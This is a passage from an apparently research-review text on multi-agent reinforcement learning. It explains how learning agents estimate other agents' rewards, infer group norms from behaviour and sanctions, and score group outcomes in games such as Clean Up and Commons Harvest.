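Only one agent learns in the sympathy framework, so it is not a method for multi-agent reinforcement learning, as Senadeera and colleagues point out. The preprint of *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) still lists training all agents at once as future work. There may be no published experiment yet in which several agents, all still learning, infer one another's rewards by IRL and train on the inferred rewards.

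The framework's classifier learns from stored behaviour, which is a problem when the observed agent is also learning. The memory then contains both the agent's early mistakes and its later, more skilled behaviour, and the classifier is trained on both as if they reflected the same preferences. As the observed agent improves, the inferred reward changes, and so does the learner's behaviour. This changes what the observed agent has to learn.

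If the estimates were accurate, two learners using the β formula would in effect become a team that gives more weight to whichever of them is worse off. This is a derivation from the formula, not a published result. It assumes that both agents calculate the same gap and divide it by the same number. One agent's ρ is then the negative of the other's, so their values of β add up to 1, and both train on β r₁ + (1 − β) r₂, where β is the first agent's value.

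The formula makes the learner most generous towards an agent that seems to be doing badly, so a selfish partner could exploit it if that partner also learns, unlike a fixed ghost. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its agents do not use reinforcement learning. They know the payoffs and infer how the partner behaves, including how readily it returns cooperation. Each agent gives the partner's payoff a fixed weight, the social weight w.

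Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore lowers the agent's own reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 3. If the agent gives weight w to its partner's reward and 1 − w to its own, cooperating earns it a higher weighted total in a single round when w is above 2/5. With a defector, the threshold is 1/5. An agent with a w of 0.5 will cooperate whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner can defect every round and get 5 each time while the agent gets 0.

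The simulations showed the same pattern over many rounds. Agents kept cooperating when both had a high enough w, but when only one did, the other exploited it. Selfish agents, with a w of 0, cooperated no more when they learned to predict their partner than when they did not. Albarracin and colleagues found that better prediction helped a little when w was near the threshold for cooperation, but could not replace concern for the partner's payoff.

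Mohamed and colleagues have come closest to the missing experiment. In their games, all agents learn at once, and each sees what happens to the others but not their rewards. However, each agent judges what happens to the others by its own reward, and does not infer the others' rewards from their choices.

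## Can an agent judge other agents' outcomes by its own rewards?

A learner can estimate another agent's reward by assuming that the agent gets what the learner would get from the same event. This avoids two of the main difficulties of IRL, because the learner needs no model of how the other agent chooses and its estimate is on the scale of its own rewards. The method can fail if the two agents have different reward functions.

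### Guessing a goal, then borrowing a value

An early version of the idea still used the other agent's actions. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent infers another agent's goal by working out what goal would have led it to take the same actions.

In one game, two agents pick up coins of three colours on a grid. Each agent is assigned a colour at random and does not know the other's. At the end, both receive the same reward, which is the square of the number of coins collected in the first agent's colour, plus the square of the number in the second agent's colour, minus the square of the number in the third colour. With four coins of each colour, the best result is 16 + 16 = 32, while picking up every coin would give only 16. An agent therefore needs to know its partner's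 colour to tell which coins to leave alone.

Each agent has a neural network that takes in the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other agent's goal, and outputs a probability for each action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other agent's position, with the two goals swapped. After each move, it adjusts the guess ten times to make the action the other agent took more probable. This amounts to inverse reinforcement learning with only three candidate rewards, using the learner's own policy to model how the other agent chooses.

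The method clearly beat three alternatives that did not explicitly estimate the other agent's goal. But Senadeera and colleagues point out that it works only for goals the learner has pursued itself. The two agents in the coin game also share one reward, so neither has a reason to act selfishly. Raileanu and colleagues found that guessing the other agent's goal also helped in a competitive game, where an agent uses the guess against its opponent.

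Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, used the idea to make a learner less selfish. Their learner imagines itself in the other agent's place and uses the future reward it would expect there as its estimate for the other agent, without inferring that agent's goal. A degree of selfishness sets how much each agent's expected reward counts. Bussmann and colleagues compare the approach to the golden rule.

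This learner needs to know only where the other agent is, not what it chooses to do. Senadeera and colleagues report that the other agent in their experiments moved at random. Its actions therefore revealed nothing about its preferences, and IRL could not have inferred its rewards from them. The learner's estimate can still be wrong, because it gives the reward that the learner itself would go on to earn from the other agent's position. An agent moving at random near an apple will usually earn less than the learner would.

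Bussmann and colleagues hand-coded the procedure for taking the other agent's perspective and hoped that later systems would learn it. They also left open which kinds of its own rewards a learner should attribute to which kinds of agents. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward for recharging should not conclude that recharging is rewarding for people too.

### Translating the other agent's situation

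Two agents may have different goals but value them similarly, as when one collects red pellets, the other collects green ones, and each cares equally about its own colour. Senadeera and colleagues designed EMOTE, the newer method mentioned earlier, for such *analogous* agents. It translates the observed agent's situation into one that the learner would react to in the same way, then uses the learner's own value for that situation.

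Suppose the learner collects red pellets and sees the observed agent step left towards a green one. In the same place, the learner would ignore the green pellet. A neural network called the *Imagination Network* redraws the scene with the green pellet in red, and the learner would now step left too. If the learner's Q-function gives this step a value of 9, EMOTE takes 9 as the step's value to the observed agent. It then calculates the observed agent's rewards from these values by rearranging the Bellman equation, as in the method of Klein and colleagues.

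The Imagination Network trains on a loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − δ) × error in predicting the observed action + δ × change made to the scene

The first part pushes the network towards scenes in which the learner would do what the observed agent did. The second part keeps the changes small, so that the network doesn't turn walls into something else. If δ is 1, the network leaves the scene unchanged, and the learner assumes that the observed agent has the same preferences as the learner, as in the method of Bussmann and colleagues. High values of δ worked well in practice.

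Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE by using it in place of the classifier in the sympathy framework. The table compares the original framework with two versions of EMOTE, one that redraws the scene cell by cell and one that redraws it as a whole. The last column shows a benchmark in which the researchers wrote the translation themselves.

| Game | Event | Original framework | EMOTE, by cell | EMOTE, whole scene | Hand-written translation |
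|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agent behind the door | Learner opens the door | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| One pellet behind the door | Learner opens the door | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Harm game, both collect pellets | Learner harms the other | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| | Learner wins | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Harm game, observed agent only attacks | Learner harms the other | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
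| | Learner wins | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The largest improvements are in the second and third games, though most margins of error are between 0.1 and 0.15. In the game with two observed agents, EMOTE did about as well as the better of the older IRL methods.

EMOTE's inferred rewards were also more consistent than the original framework's. The framework's inferred reward for opening the door once again changed sign between the two layouts of the door game. EMOTE inferred similar rewards in both layouts: positive for the observed agent's pellets, slightly positive for opening the door, and about −1 for an ordinary step, which matches the learner's own reward for a step. EMOTE also inferred that being harmed is bad for the observed agent in both harm games, while the original framework did so in only one.

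However, steady estimates can still be inaccurate. EMOTE ties its estimates to the learner's own rewards, which were the same in both door layouts, so a method that simply returned those rewards would have given identical estimates in both. Senadeera and colleagues describe the inferred reward as unique because each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, but EMOTE arrives at this Q-function by assuming that the agents are analogous. It would give the same estimate for an observed agent that moved in the same way but valued its pellets at 1 instead of 10.

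EMOTE has the advantage that people can look at the translated scenes. The network usually turned the learner's own pellets into bare floor and the observed agent's pellets into the learner's. In the harm games, it learned to reverse the state of the button that determines which agent can attack, because the observed agent behaves with the button off as the learner does with it on. It turned "off" into about 0.8 and "on" into about 0.2.

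The scenes also show the network making mistakes. When one pellet was behind the door, it sometimes turned the button in front of the door into one of the learner's pellets, since the observed agent kept heading that way. This error may be why learners with EMOTE did better, opening the door more often than those with the hand-written translation, which treats the button as floor. Senadeera and colleagues instead argue that the learner's Q-function is more accurate for scenes with bare floor, and that EMOTE's translations contain more of it.

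They expect EMOTE to fail when the observed agent's goals are more complex than the learner's, or when the two agents have little in common, such as when one collects items and the other explores. If the observed agent were a person, its goals would usually be more complex than the learner's.

### Learning one's own reward and applying it to others

Mohamed and colleagues, whose agents all learn at once, do without a translation, because all agents in their main experiments have the same reward function. Each agent predicts the others' rewards with a model of its own reward, and Mohamed and colleagues call these predictions self-referenced. The agents see one another's observations and actions during training, which works as follows:

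1. Each agent fits a *reward model* to its own experience. The model takes in an observation, an action and the next observation, and predicts the reward.
2. The agent applies this model to what the others observed and did. This works because the agents' observations are all centred on the agent itself, so eating an apple looks the same from any agent's position.
3. It keeps a gradually fading running total of each agent's estimated rewards, like the agents of Hughes and colleagues.
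4. It calculates a social preference from these totals.

An agent that has settled into cleaning the river may go a long time without eating an apple, and its reward model could lose the ability to recognise when one is eaten. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training the model on them. The social preference stays off for the first 20,000 steps to give the model time to learn.

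A running total counts only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off even though apples will soon grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues correct this with a *look-ahead*. Their agents have a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given observation. The learner applies its own critic to the other agent's observation and adds the result:

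outcome = running total + γ × (1 − γ)/(1 − d) × critic's value of the next observation

Here d is the factor by which the running total shrinks at each step. The fraction puts the two terms on the same scale. If γ is 0.99 and d is 0.95, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a running total that approaches 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, while the critic's value approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The fraction is then 0.2, and multiplying the critic's value by it gives 20.

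Suppose an agent that has just stripped a patch of apples has a running total of 6 and prospects worth 1 on this scale, while a cleaner has a total of 0 and prospects worth 5. The first agent leads by 6 on running totals, but by only 7 − 5 = 2 when the look-ahead adds each agent's prospects.

### In the reward or in the update

The agent can use the estimate in two parts of the learning process. The first is the reward. The agent trains on its own reward plus the social preference, much like the combined reward in earlier sections. Mohamed and colleagues call this *self-referenced reward*.

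The second is the weight on each policy update. The agents learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which gives each action a score, called the *advantage*, for how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. PPO makes actions with positive scores more likely. In *self-referenced advantage*, the agent's reward and critic stay selfish, but the agent also uses its own reward model and critic to calculate a score for each of the other agents, and adds these scores to its own.

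Suppose an agent scores −0.5 for pulling the lever, and the others get to the door and score 1 on average. If the others' average counts three times as much as the agent's own score, the total is −0.5 + 3 × 1 = 2.5, and the agent becomes more likely to pull the lever again. If the others' scores don't depend on the agent's action, they only add noise, which averages out over many updates.

Whether a social preference works better in the reward or in the update depends on the preference. Inequity aversion worked only in the reward, where the agent is penalised at every step for being ahead. In the update, being ahead only changes how much each agent's score counts, so the agent has no reason to stop being ahead. For a benevolent preference, which values the others' average outcome, the update was usually the safer choice. One drawback is that self-referenced advantage does not maximise any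 fixed objective, so its weight on the others cannot be converted into a social weight.

### Three dilemmas

Mohamed and colleagues tested the method in Escape Room and Clean Up with five agents and in Commons Harvest with seven. For comparison, they also trained selfish learners and learners that received the others' true rewards. Every agent was an independent PPO learner that shared no networks with the others. They chose the settings for each type of learner using three *seeds*, which are starting points for the random numbers in a run. They then trained each type from scratch with its chosen settings on eight new seeds and reported only those results.

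In Escape Room, inequity-averse agents with self-referenced rewards and the look-ahead reached the best possible total of 17 on every seed. Benevolent agents with self-referenced advantage averaged 15.7, and selfish agents averaged about 0. Benevolent agents that used the estimates in the reward without the look-ahead never started to cooperate. No agent had reached an open door, so their reward models had no example of what happens there.

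Even in the successful groups, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost 1 each time. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns across episodes, which reduced the gains of an agent that had been ahead. The agents then shared the work, and the worst-off one gained about 1.3 per episode in one version, but the group's total fell to about 13. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was, and each pulled first with a probability of 0.35. The chance that exactly three of five do so is 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18, which matches how often it happened. Replacing the estimates with true returns hardly helped.

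The table shows the results for the other two games, with the group's total return and the return of its poorest agent.

| Social preference | Source of the others' rewards | Clean Up, total | Clean Up, poorest | Commons Harvest, total | Commons Harvest, poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | – | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence | True rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence | Estimates, in the reward | 1,512 | 0 | −1,604 | −522 |
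| Benevolence | Estimates, in the update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion | True rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimates, in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

In **Clean Up**, the benevolent agents with true rewards ate 1,530 apples between them, but the poorest agent got none. The group had split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. Benevolence doesn't penalise this inequality, because it counts the others' average reward, however that is divided. The inequity-averse agents with self-referenced rewards ate about 12% fewer apples, and each got about a fifth of them. The difference between the totals may be due to chance, given the margins of error (289 and 93 apples), but the difference for the poorest agent (0 compared with 252) is far too large to be.

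The even division depended on inequity aversion and the look-ahead, not on self-reference alone. Benevolent agents that added the same kind of estimates to their reward also left the poorest agent with nothing. Without the look-ahead, inequity-averse agents ate 964 apples when they used true rewards and fewer when they used estimates. Adding the look-ahead roughly doubled the total for agents using estimates.

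Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten seem much further ahead of a cleaner than it is, and that agents with a strong aversion to being ahead then stop eating. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly. It would help to compare these agents with ones that have both true rewards and the look-ahead, but the researchers report results for such agents only with a partial view of the map.

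In **Commons Harvest**, self-referenced agents did worse than the best agents with true rewards. Benevolent agents with self-referenced advantage ate 416 apples, about twice as many as selfish agents, and on average ate them about four times as late. But the control agents mentioned earlier, which only rescaled their own reward, ate 302. The two results' margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from concern for others.

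The results in this game were weaker partly because the reward model was less suitable. It was a small addition to the policy network, whose features had not been trained to recognise rewards. The large penalty for being hit by the beam also dominated what it learned. The two large negative totals in the table have margins of error above 4,500, so they probably come from a few runs in which the agents kept firing at one another.

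True rewards did not produce a fair outcome here either. When the agents were benevolent, one of them ate about 560 of the 657 apples. The poorest agent did best when the agents were selfish or had a rescaled reward, which left everyone with a similar, small harvest.

### When agents see only part of the map

In the experiments above, every agent saw the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues then retrained all learners for 7 million steps instead of 5 million, with each agent seeing only the 15 × 15 cells around it. Benevolent agents with self-referenced advantage still ate about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, but the inequity-averse agents, which had divided the apples evenly when they saw the whole map, ate none.

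The reward estimates were not to blame. They still had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards, as high as with the full view. The problem was the look-ahead, as a comparison of inequity-averse agents in Clean Up shows:

| Source of the others' rewards | Apples with the look-ahead | Apples without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referenced estimates | 0 | 111 |
| True rewards | 0 | 573 |

The learner's critic has learned to estimate the value of the learner's own observations. An agent that spends its time in the orchard rarely sees the river and its waste, so its critic's estimate for a cleaner's observations may be far off. If so, an inequity-averse agent reacts to a gap that does not exist, whereas the same error in the policy update only adds noise.

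The look-ahead made inequity aversion work when agents had the full view but fail when they had the partial one. It may not be the whole explanation for the failure, since removing it brought back only 111 apples. However, that experiment kept the weights the researchers had chosen for agents with the look-ahead, while the agents with true rewards and no look-ahead had their own weights. Still, the results show that recognising what another agent has just received is much easier than judging how well it will do later.

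Networks that can remember earlier observations helped in Clean Up, where benevolent agents with self-referenced advantage ate 1,725 apples and inequity-averse agents recovered to about 400. In Commons Harvest, agents with memory did not catch up even when they trained for twice as long. Only benevolent agents with true rewards kept improving, and one version left its poorest agent better off than any self-referenced learner did.

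### Reading another agent's needs from its expressions

A learner may not see the event that another agent finds rewarding, but it may see signs of how that agent is doing. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied agents that try to keep an internal state, such as their energy, close to a target. An agent's *drive* measures how far its state is from the target, and the agent gets a reward when its drive falls.

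In the simplest experiment, one agent has food and the other has none. At each step, the first agent can either eat or pass food to its partner, which cannot act at all. An agent's energy is high or low, and food makes it high. Without food, high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers coupled the agents by giving the first one the drive

D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

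In the terms used here, this is an altruism level of 0.5, or a social weight of 1/3. The drive is 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy, a difference of about 2.94. If the first agent has high energy and its partner has low energy, passing food reduces the partner's drive by 2.94, which counts for half, or 1.47. Passing also carries a 10% risk that the first agent's own energy drops, which raises its drive by 0.29 on average. Passing is therefore better than eating. Without the coupling, passing brings the first agent only the risk, so it should always eat.

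In the simulations, coupled agents passed food and kept both agents alive for long periods, while uncoupled agents rarely did. Showing an uncoupled agent its partner's energy made no difference, because this information gave it no reason to help. The same information made help more efficient when the agent was also coupled, since it then passed food mainly when its partner needed it.

Yoshida and Man then hid the partner's energy and let the agent see only an outward expression, a list of five numbers that depends on the energy. The agent learned to decode its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner's expression. As the decoder improved, the agent learned to share food. IRL could not have done this, because the partner never acts.

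The method relies on both agents expressing the same state in the same way, which Yoshida and Man built into the simulation. If the partner expressed its states differently, the agent would misread them and couldn't notice the error, because it never learns its partner's true energy.

### When others want something else

The main objection to judging other agents' outcomes by an agent's own rewards is that the others may have different preferences. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that when rewards differ, their method estimates what the learner would get in another agent's place rather than what that agent gets.

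This can go wrong even in the opening example of the room with the door. The learner there can pull the lever but never earns anything at the door, so its reward model will probably estimate a reward of 0 for the other agent going through. The learner then keeps the door shut at any social weight below 1. Self-reference succeeded in Escape Room because any agent there can go to the door and find out what reward it gives.

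Opposite preferences are worse, because the inferred reward then has the wrong sign. Suppose the learner likes open doors and the other agent wants its door shut. If the other agent backs away each time the door opens, a learner that relies on self-reference will not take this as evidence, because it looks at what happens to others, not at what they choose. People also tend to assume that others share their preferences, according to psychology research cited by Mohamed and colleagues.

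They ran one test of this problem. In Clean Up, they gave two of the five agents a reward of 2 for each apple instead of 1 and kept the settings they had chosen for identical rewards. For each social preference, the self-referenced learners left their poorest agent better off than the learners with true rewards did:

| Social preference | Poorest agent, true rewards | Poorest agent, self-referenced |
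|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 101 |
| Inequity aversion | 117 | 224 |
| Weighted sum of own and others' outcomes | 16 | 121 |

This result cannot settle whether self-reference copes well with different values. Whichever learner the researchers used, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, and so ended up with about twice the return. Even the agents that saw the true rewards did not act on the difference, so self-referenced agents could hardly do worse by not seeing it.

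Suppose two agents, one of each kind, share 200 apples. A self-referenced agent that wants equality would aim for 100 each, which gives true returns of 200 and 100. If it used the true rewards, it would aim for about 67 apples for the agent that values them more and 133 for the other, so that both get a return of about 133. An agent that used the true rewards but wanted the highest total would leave every apple to the one that values them more. Misjudging others' values can therefore lead an agent to help too much or too little, depending on its social preference.

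Mohamed and colleagues suggest a better test, in which agents see the true rewards and have a strong aversion to being ahead. If these agents divided the apples by value, researchers could measure what self-referenced agents lose by not doing so. The agents' rewards also differed only mildly in the existing test, because every agent liked apples. A method that relies only on the learner's own reward cannot handle agents that are rewarded for entirely different events.

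Mohamed and colleagues propose, as one remedy, treating the learner's own reward as a first guess and correcting it by IRL. Suppose a learner values going through a door at 2 more than turning away. It is 90% sure that another agent does too, and gives a 10% chance to the opposite preference. If the other agent chooses noisily with a rationality parameter of 1 and turns away twice, the learner's confidence that they share a preference falls to 14%. This correction requires an assumption about how the other agent chooses, which the learner didn't need when it relied only on its own reward. But a learner with a reasonable first guess needs far fewer observations than one that starts with no idea of what others want.

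## Can a reward for acceptable conduct be learned from observed groups?

The methods described so far estimate how good an event is for a particular agent. A learner can also watch a group, estimate which conduct its members accept, and use that estimate as the inferred reward. Many standards of conduct exist because they protect a group's members, so the two estimates will often favour the same actions, though they can favour opposite ones.

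### When a group's standard and an agent's welfare conflict

Suppose a group of agents shares the room with the door. Some wear blue hats and others wear green, and each gains 10 by walking through the door. By custom, whoever is at the lever opens the door for agents in blue hats but not for those in green, and the group punishes anyone who breaks this rule.

A learner that infers each agent's reward finds that agents in blue hats and agents in green hats both value the open door at 10. It opens the door for either if its social weight is above 1/11. A learner that infers the group's standard might instead infer a reward of 10 for opening the door to an agent in a blue hat and −10 for opening it to one in a green hat. It then never lets an agent in a green hat through, and a higher social weight only strengthens this preference.

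In other cases, following a standard works better than adding up welfare. In Clean Up, the benevolent agents of Mohamed and colleagues left nearly all the cleaning to two agents, who received almost no reward. A rule that everyone takes a turn in the river would have prevented this. Standards can also settle questions that caring about others leaves open, such as whose turn it is to pull the lever.

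The two approaches also need the learner to watch different agents. In the Pacman experiments of Senadeera and colleagues, the learner watched the ghost and inferred that being attacked is bad for the ghost. A learner that watches other players can learn that players here don't attack ghosts, without estimating anything about the ghosts. If the players did attack ghosts, the learner would conclude that attacking is acceptable, however hard the ghosts tried to escape.

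### Players who spare the ghosts

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) tested this second approach in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. In their version of Pac-Man, eating a ghost earns 200 points, but the learner has to pick up the standard of not eating ghosts. They would have preferred recordings of people, but for simplicity they generated 100 games with a policy trained with an extra penalty of 1,000 points for every ghost it ate. They replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error.

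They then used IRL to estimate a weight for each of four events, and rescaled the weights so that their total size matched that of the game's own rewards, as Senadeera and colleagues later did. The table shows the result, with the scaling worked out from the published weights.

| Event | Reward in the game | Reward of the demonstrating policy | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
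| Winning | 500 | 500 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −800 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −500 | −225 |

The method clearly recovered the standard but overestimated how much it matters. Eating a ghost was as bad as missing 80 dots for the demonstrating policy, but as bad as missing about 340 under the inferred reward.

Noothigattu and colleagues did not train the learner on a combined reward. They trained one policy on the task reward and another, the constraint policy, on the inferred reward. A *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns which of several options pays best in which situation, then chooses at every step which policy makes the next move. It sees only how far away the nearest edible ghost is, and learns from the score

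w × (inferred reward + γ V_C(s′)) + (1 − w) × (task reward + γ V_R(s′))

V_C is the expected future inferred reward from the next state under the constraint policy, and V_R is the expected future task reward under the other policy. The paper's weight, λ, has the same function as the social weight.

The learner ate many ghosts when the weight w was 0.215 or less, and almost none when it was 0.22 or more. A rough calculation that counts only immediate rewards gives a similar threshold. Eating a ghost is then worth (1 − w) × 200 − w × 930, where 930 is the inferred penalty, and this falls to 0 when w is about 0.18. A larger inferred penalty lowers the threshold, so if an IRL method exaggerates a taboo, the learner starts to respect it at a lower weight.

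At moderate weights above the threshold, the bandit learned to use the constraint policy whenever there was an edible ghost in the maze, and the task policy the rest of the time, when breaking the rule was impossible. An observer can see which policy is in control at each step. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) explain in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, a longer account of the same work, that they combined policies rather than rewards for this reason.

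Switching between a task policy and a constraint policy can waste moves. The task policy was trained in a game where it could eat ghosts after taking a power pellet, so it may detour for a pellet, even though the constraint policy then takes over and leaves the ghosts alone. A single policy trained on both rewards would learn to value the pellet less.

The experiment also left the bandit little room to improve on the constraint policy. The demonstrating policy played to win, so its recordings showed how to play the game well in addition to how to behave acceptably. The constraint policy alone averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, and the maximum score without eating ghosts is 1,370. Switching between policies should help more when the demonstrators follow a rule reliably but perform the task badly. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) treats the method as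 representative of most reinforcement learning research on value alignment, in which an agent pursues a non-moral reward within ethical constraints.

### Learning from what a group punishes

Recorded behaviour shows what agents do, which isn't always what they approve of. Punishment is more direct evidence of disapproval. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn from public punishment. Its examples include drivers honking at one another and customers leaving one-star reviews. These signals are available even when companies keep their agents' rewards private.

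In these games, an agent can zap another agent within range. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and reduces its reward by 10. Whenever one agent could zap another, all agents receive a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired. The record counts as disapproval if the agent fired and as approval if it didn't.

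Each agent trains a classifier on these records to predict whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. The prediction determines an extra reward, which the agent adds to its task reward:

- If it zaps another agent and the classifier gives disapproval a probability of at least 50%, it gains α.
- If it zaps another agent and the probability is lower, it loses β, which was twice α in the main experiments.
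- If it does not zap anyone, it gets nothing extra.

So the agents receive the inferred reward for *enforcing* the group's standard, not for meeting it. They meet it because the others would otherwise zap them. A single such agent among selfish ones would therefore punish others according to the group's standard, but would have no more reason than a selfish agent to meet that standard itself.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games in which a group has to agree on one of several ways to cooperate. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents can replant berries as red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get the same bonus from green ones. The second game is a version of Clean Up with two types of pollution, where apples grow only if agents clean one type more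 than the other. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its most recent work and can turn grey when it eats, so free riders are easy to spot.

In both games, groups with the classifier earned more in total than groups without it, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. On average over 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, more than half the berries ended up the same colour. Agents in groups with the classifier zapped one another at least as often as those in groups without it, and more often in Clean Up, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they zapped. Agents that worked against the dominant colour became more likely to be punished than those that supported it.

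The classifier has no information about why one agent zapped another. Agents in these games zap one another to get at food as well as to punish, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the classifier may first learn a standard as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry. Observers therefore have trouble telling whether an agent punishes out of principle or self-interest, much as they have trouble telling whether it helps out of altruism or enjoyment.

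Three further experiments in Clean Up changed parts of the design:

- **Letting the classifier keep learning.** In the main experiments, the researchers stopped its training after 50 million steps. Without this stop, the group's return rose quickly and then collapsed. Once agents no longer do something, nobody punishes it, and the classifier may forget that it was forbidden.
- **Showing each agent only the punishments it witnesses.** The agents still did better than those without a classifier, but worse than with public records.
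- **Making the reward and the penalty for zapping equal**, at 0.9. This lowered the group's return slightly.

A frozen classifier cannot adjust when a group changes what it considers acceptable, which is a serious limitation for a learner meant to adapt to local customs.

### Learning how much a group shares

Both of these experiments used simulated groups, whereas Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, recorded people playing a simplified version of Overcooked. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had found Latinos in the US to be more collectivistic on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

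The participant and another player each cook onion soup in their own half of a kitchen, and earn 10 points for every soup they deliver within 60 seconds. The participant has onions close to the stove, while the other player has to walk much further for them and regularly calls for help. The participant can help by putting an onion on a counter between the two halves, but this takes time away from cooking. Participants did not know that the other player was a program.

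In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup on average and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is statistically significant but less than half the standard deviation within either group (0.28 and 0.21), so a person's group is a poor predictor of how much that person will share. The groups did not differ significantly in the last round. By then, participants had swapped sides for a round, and those who had received onions from the other player shared considerably more than before. An AI system that learned a group's "values" from the first round would have learned a level of sharing that a single friendly encounter can change.

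Oliveira and colleagues used IRL to estimate one reward function for each group. Both functions gave a high reward for onions in the player's own pot. The function for Latino participants gave more reward than the other group's function for an onion on the shared counter and for the other player holding one. To compare the functions, the researchers divided the average reward each gave to a recorded stretch of sharing by the average it gave to a recorded stretch of cooking. The function for Latino participants had the higher ratio, and both ratios fell between those of functions trained on players who always shared and on players who never did.

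This method doesn't require researchers to choose a social weight. Each function covers both cooking and helping, so the balance between them comes from the participants. Villin and Dimitrakakis treated such a mixture of self-interest and altruism as a problem, but the researchers want it here because the AI system is supposed to be as generous as the group.

They then tested the reward functions in six new kitchen layouts without further training, and the function for Latino participants again had the higher sharing ratio in every layout. The functions therefore still favour sharing to different degrees in new situations, but the ratio measures rewards, not how often an agent would share.

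A harder test used a different game from Overcooked. At each of 100 steps, an agent can keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. Each agent loses 1 or 2 units per step, 1.2 on average. The first agent earns roughly 1.25 per step and barely breaks even, while the poorer agent earns about 0.25. The first agent receives the rewards inferred in Overcooked, plus a penalty of 1 whenever it runs out of money. Oliveira and colleagues trained a policy for each group with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the one based on Latino participants donated more often.

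However, the researchers had to match the two tasks by hand. They decided that the other player having an onion corresponds to the other agent having money, and that onions in one's own pot correspond to one's own money. Given this mapping, a reward function that valued the other player's onions more was likely to produce more donations. The result shows that learned rewards can influence behaviour in a new task, but not that an AI system can work out for itself which parts of the new task they apply to.

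### Scoring the outcome for the whole group

A group's conduct can also be judged by its results. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained five agents in a version of Commons Harvest to meet standards set outside the group. A formula scores each finished episode, and nobody demonstrates good behaviour or punishes bad behaviour.

Their formulas measure four things. *Efficiency* is the group's total reward divided by the length of the episode. *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it is 1 when everyone earns the same. *Sustainability* is the average time at which agents receive their rewards, which is early if they strip the orchard right away. *Peace* is the share of time that agents are in the game rather than tagged out by another agent.

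Each formula can give a bad outcome a high score. The table shows four invented episodes with five agents and 1,000 steps. It lists total apples, which give the same ranking as efficiency.

| What happens | Total apples | Equality | Average time of eating | Total × equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent eats 10 apples early, and the orchard dies | 50 | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| One agent eats 480 apples and the others 5 each | 500 | 0.24 | 500 | 120 |
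| Each agent eats 80 apples | 400 | 1 | 500 | 400 |
| Each agent eats a single apple on the last step | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |

The second episode scores highest on efficiency and the fourth on sustainability. Something like the second has happened in practice. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that groups in a similar game earned a very high total when one agent never learned to collect apples, because there was one fewer agent to overharvest. The paper therefore also multiplied the total by equality. Caftory and colleagues use such products as goals.

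Multiplying efficiency by equality avoids the need to put the two measures on a common scale, since doubling every efficiency score leaves the ranking of episodes unchanged. The product still determines how much extra efficiency makes up for a loss of equality. For example, 100 apples with an equality of 0.5 count as much as 50 apples shared equally.

An agent cannot learn much from a single score at the end of an episode, so the method trains a *reward model* that spreads the judgment over individual steps:

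1. The agents play an episode, and the chosen formula scores it. A memory holds up to 5,000 scored episodes.
2. The reward model takes in what one agent saw and did at one step, and predicts a reward. All agents share the same model.
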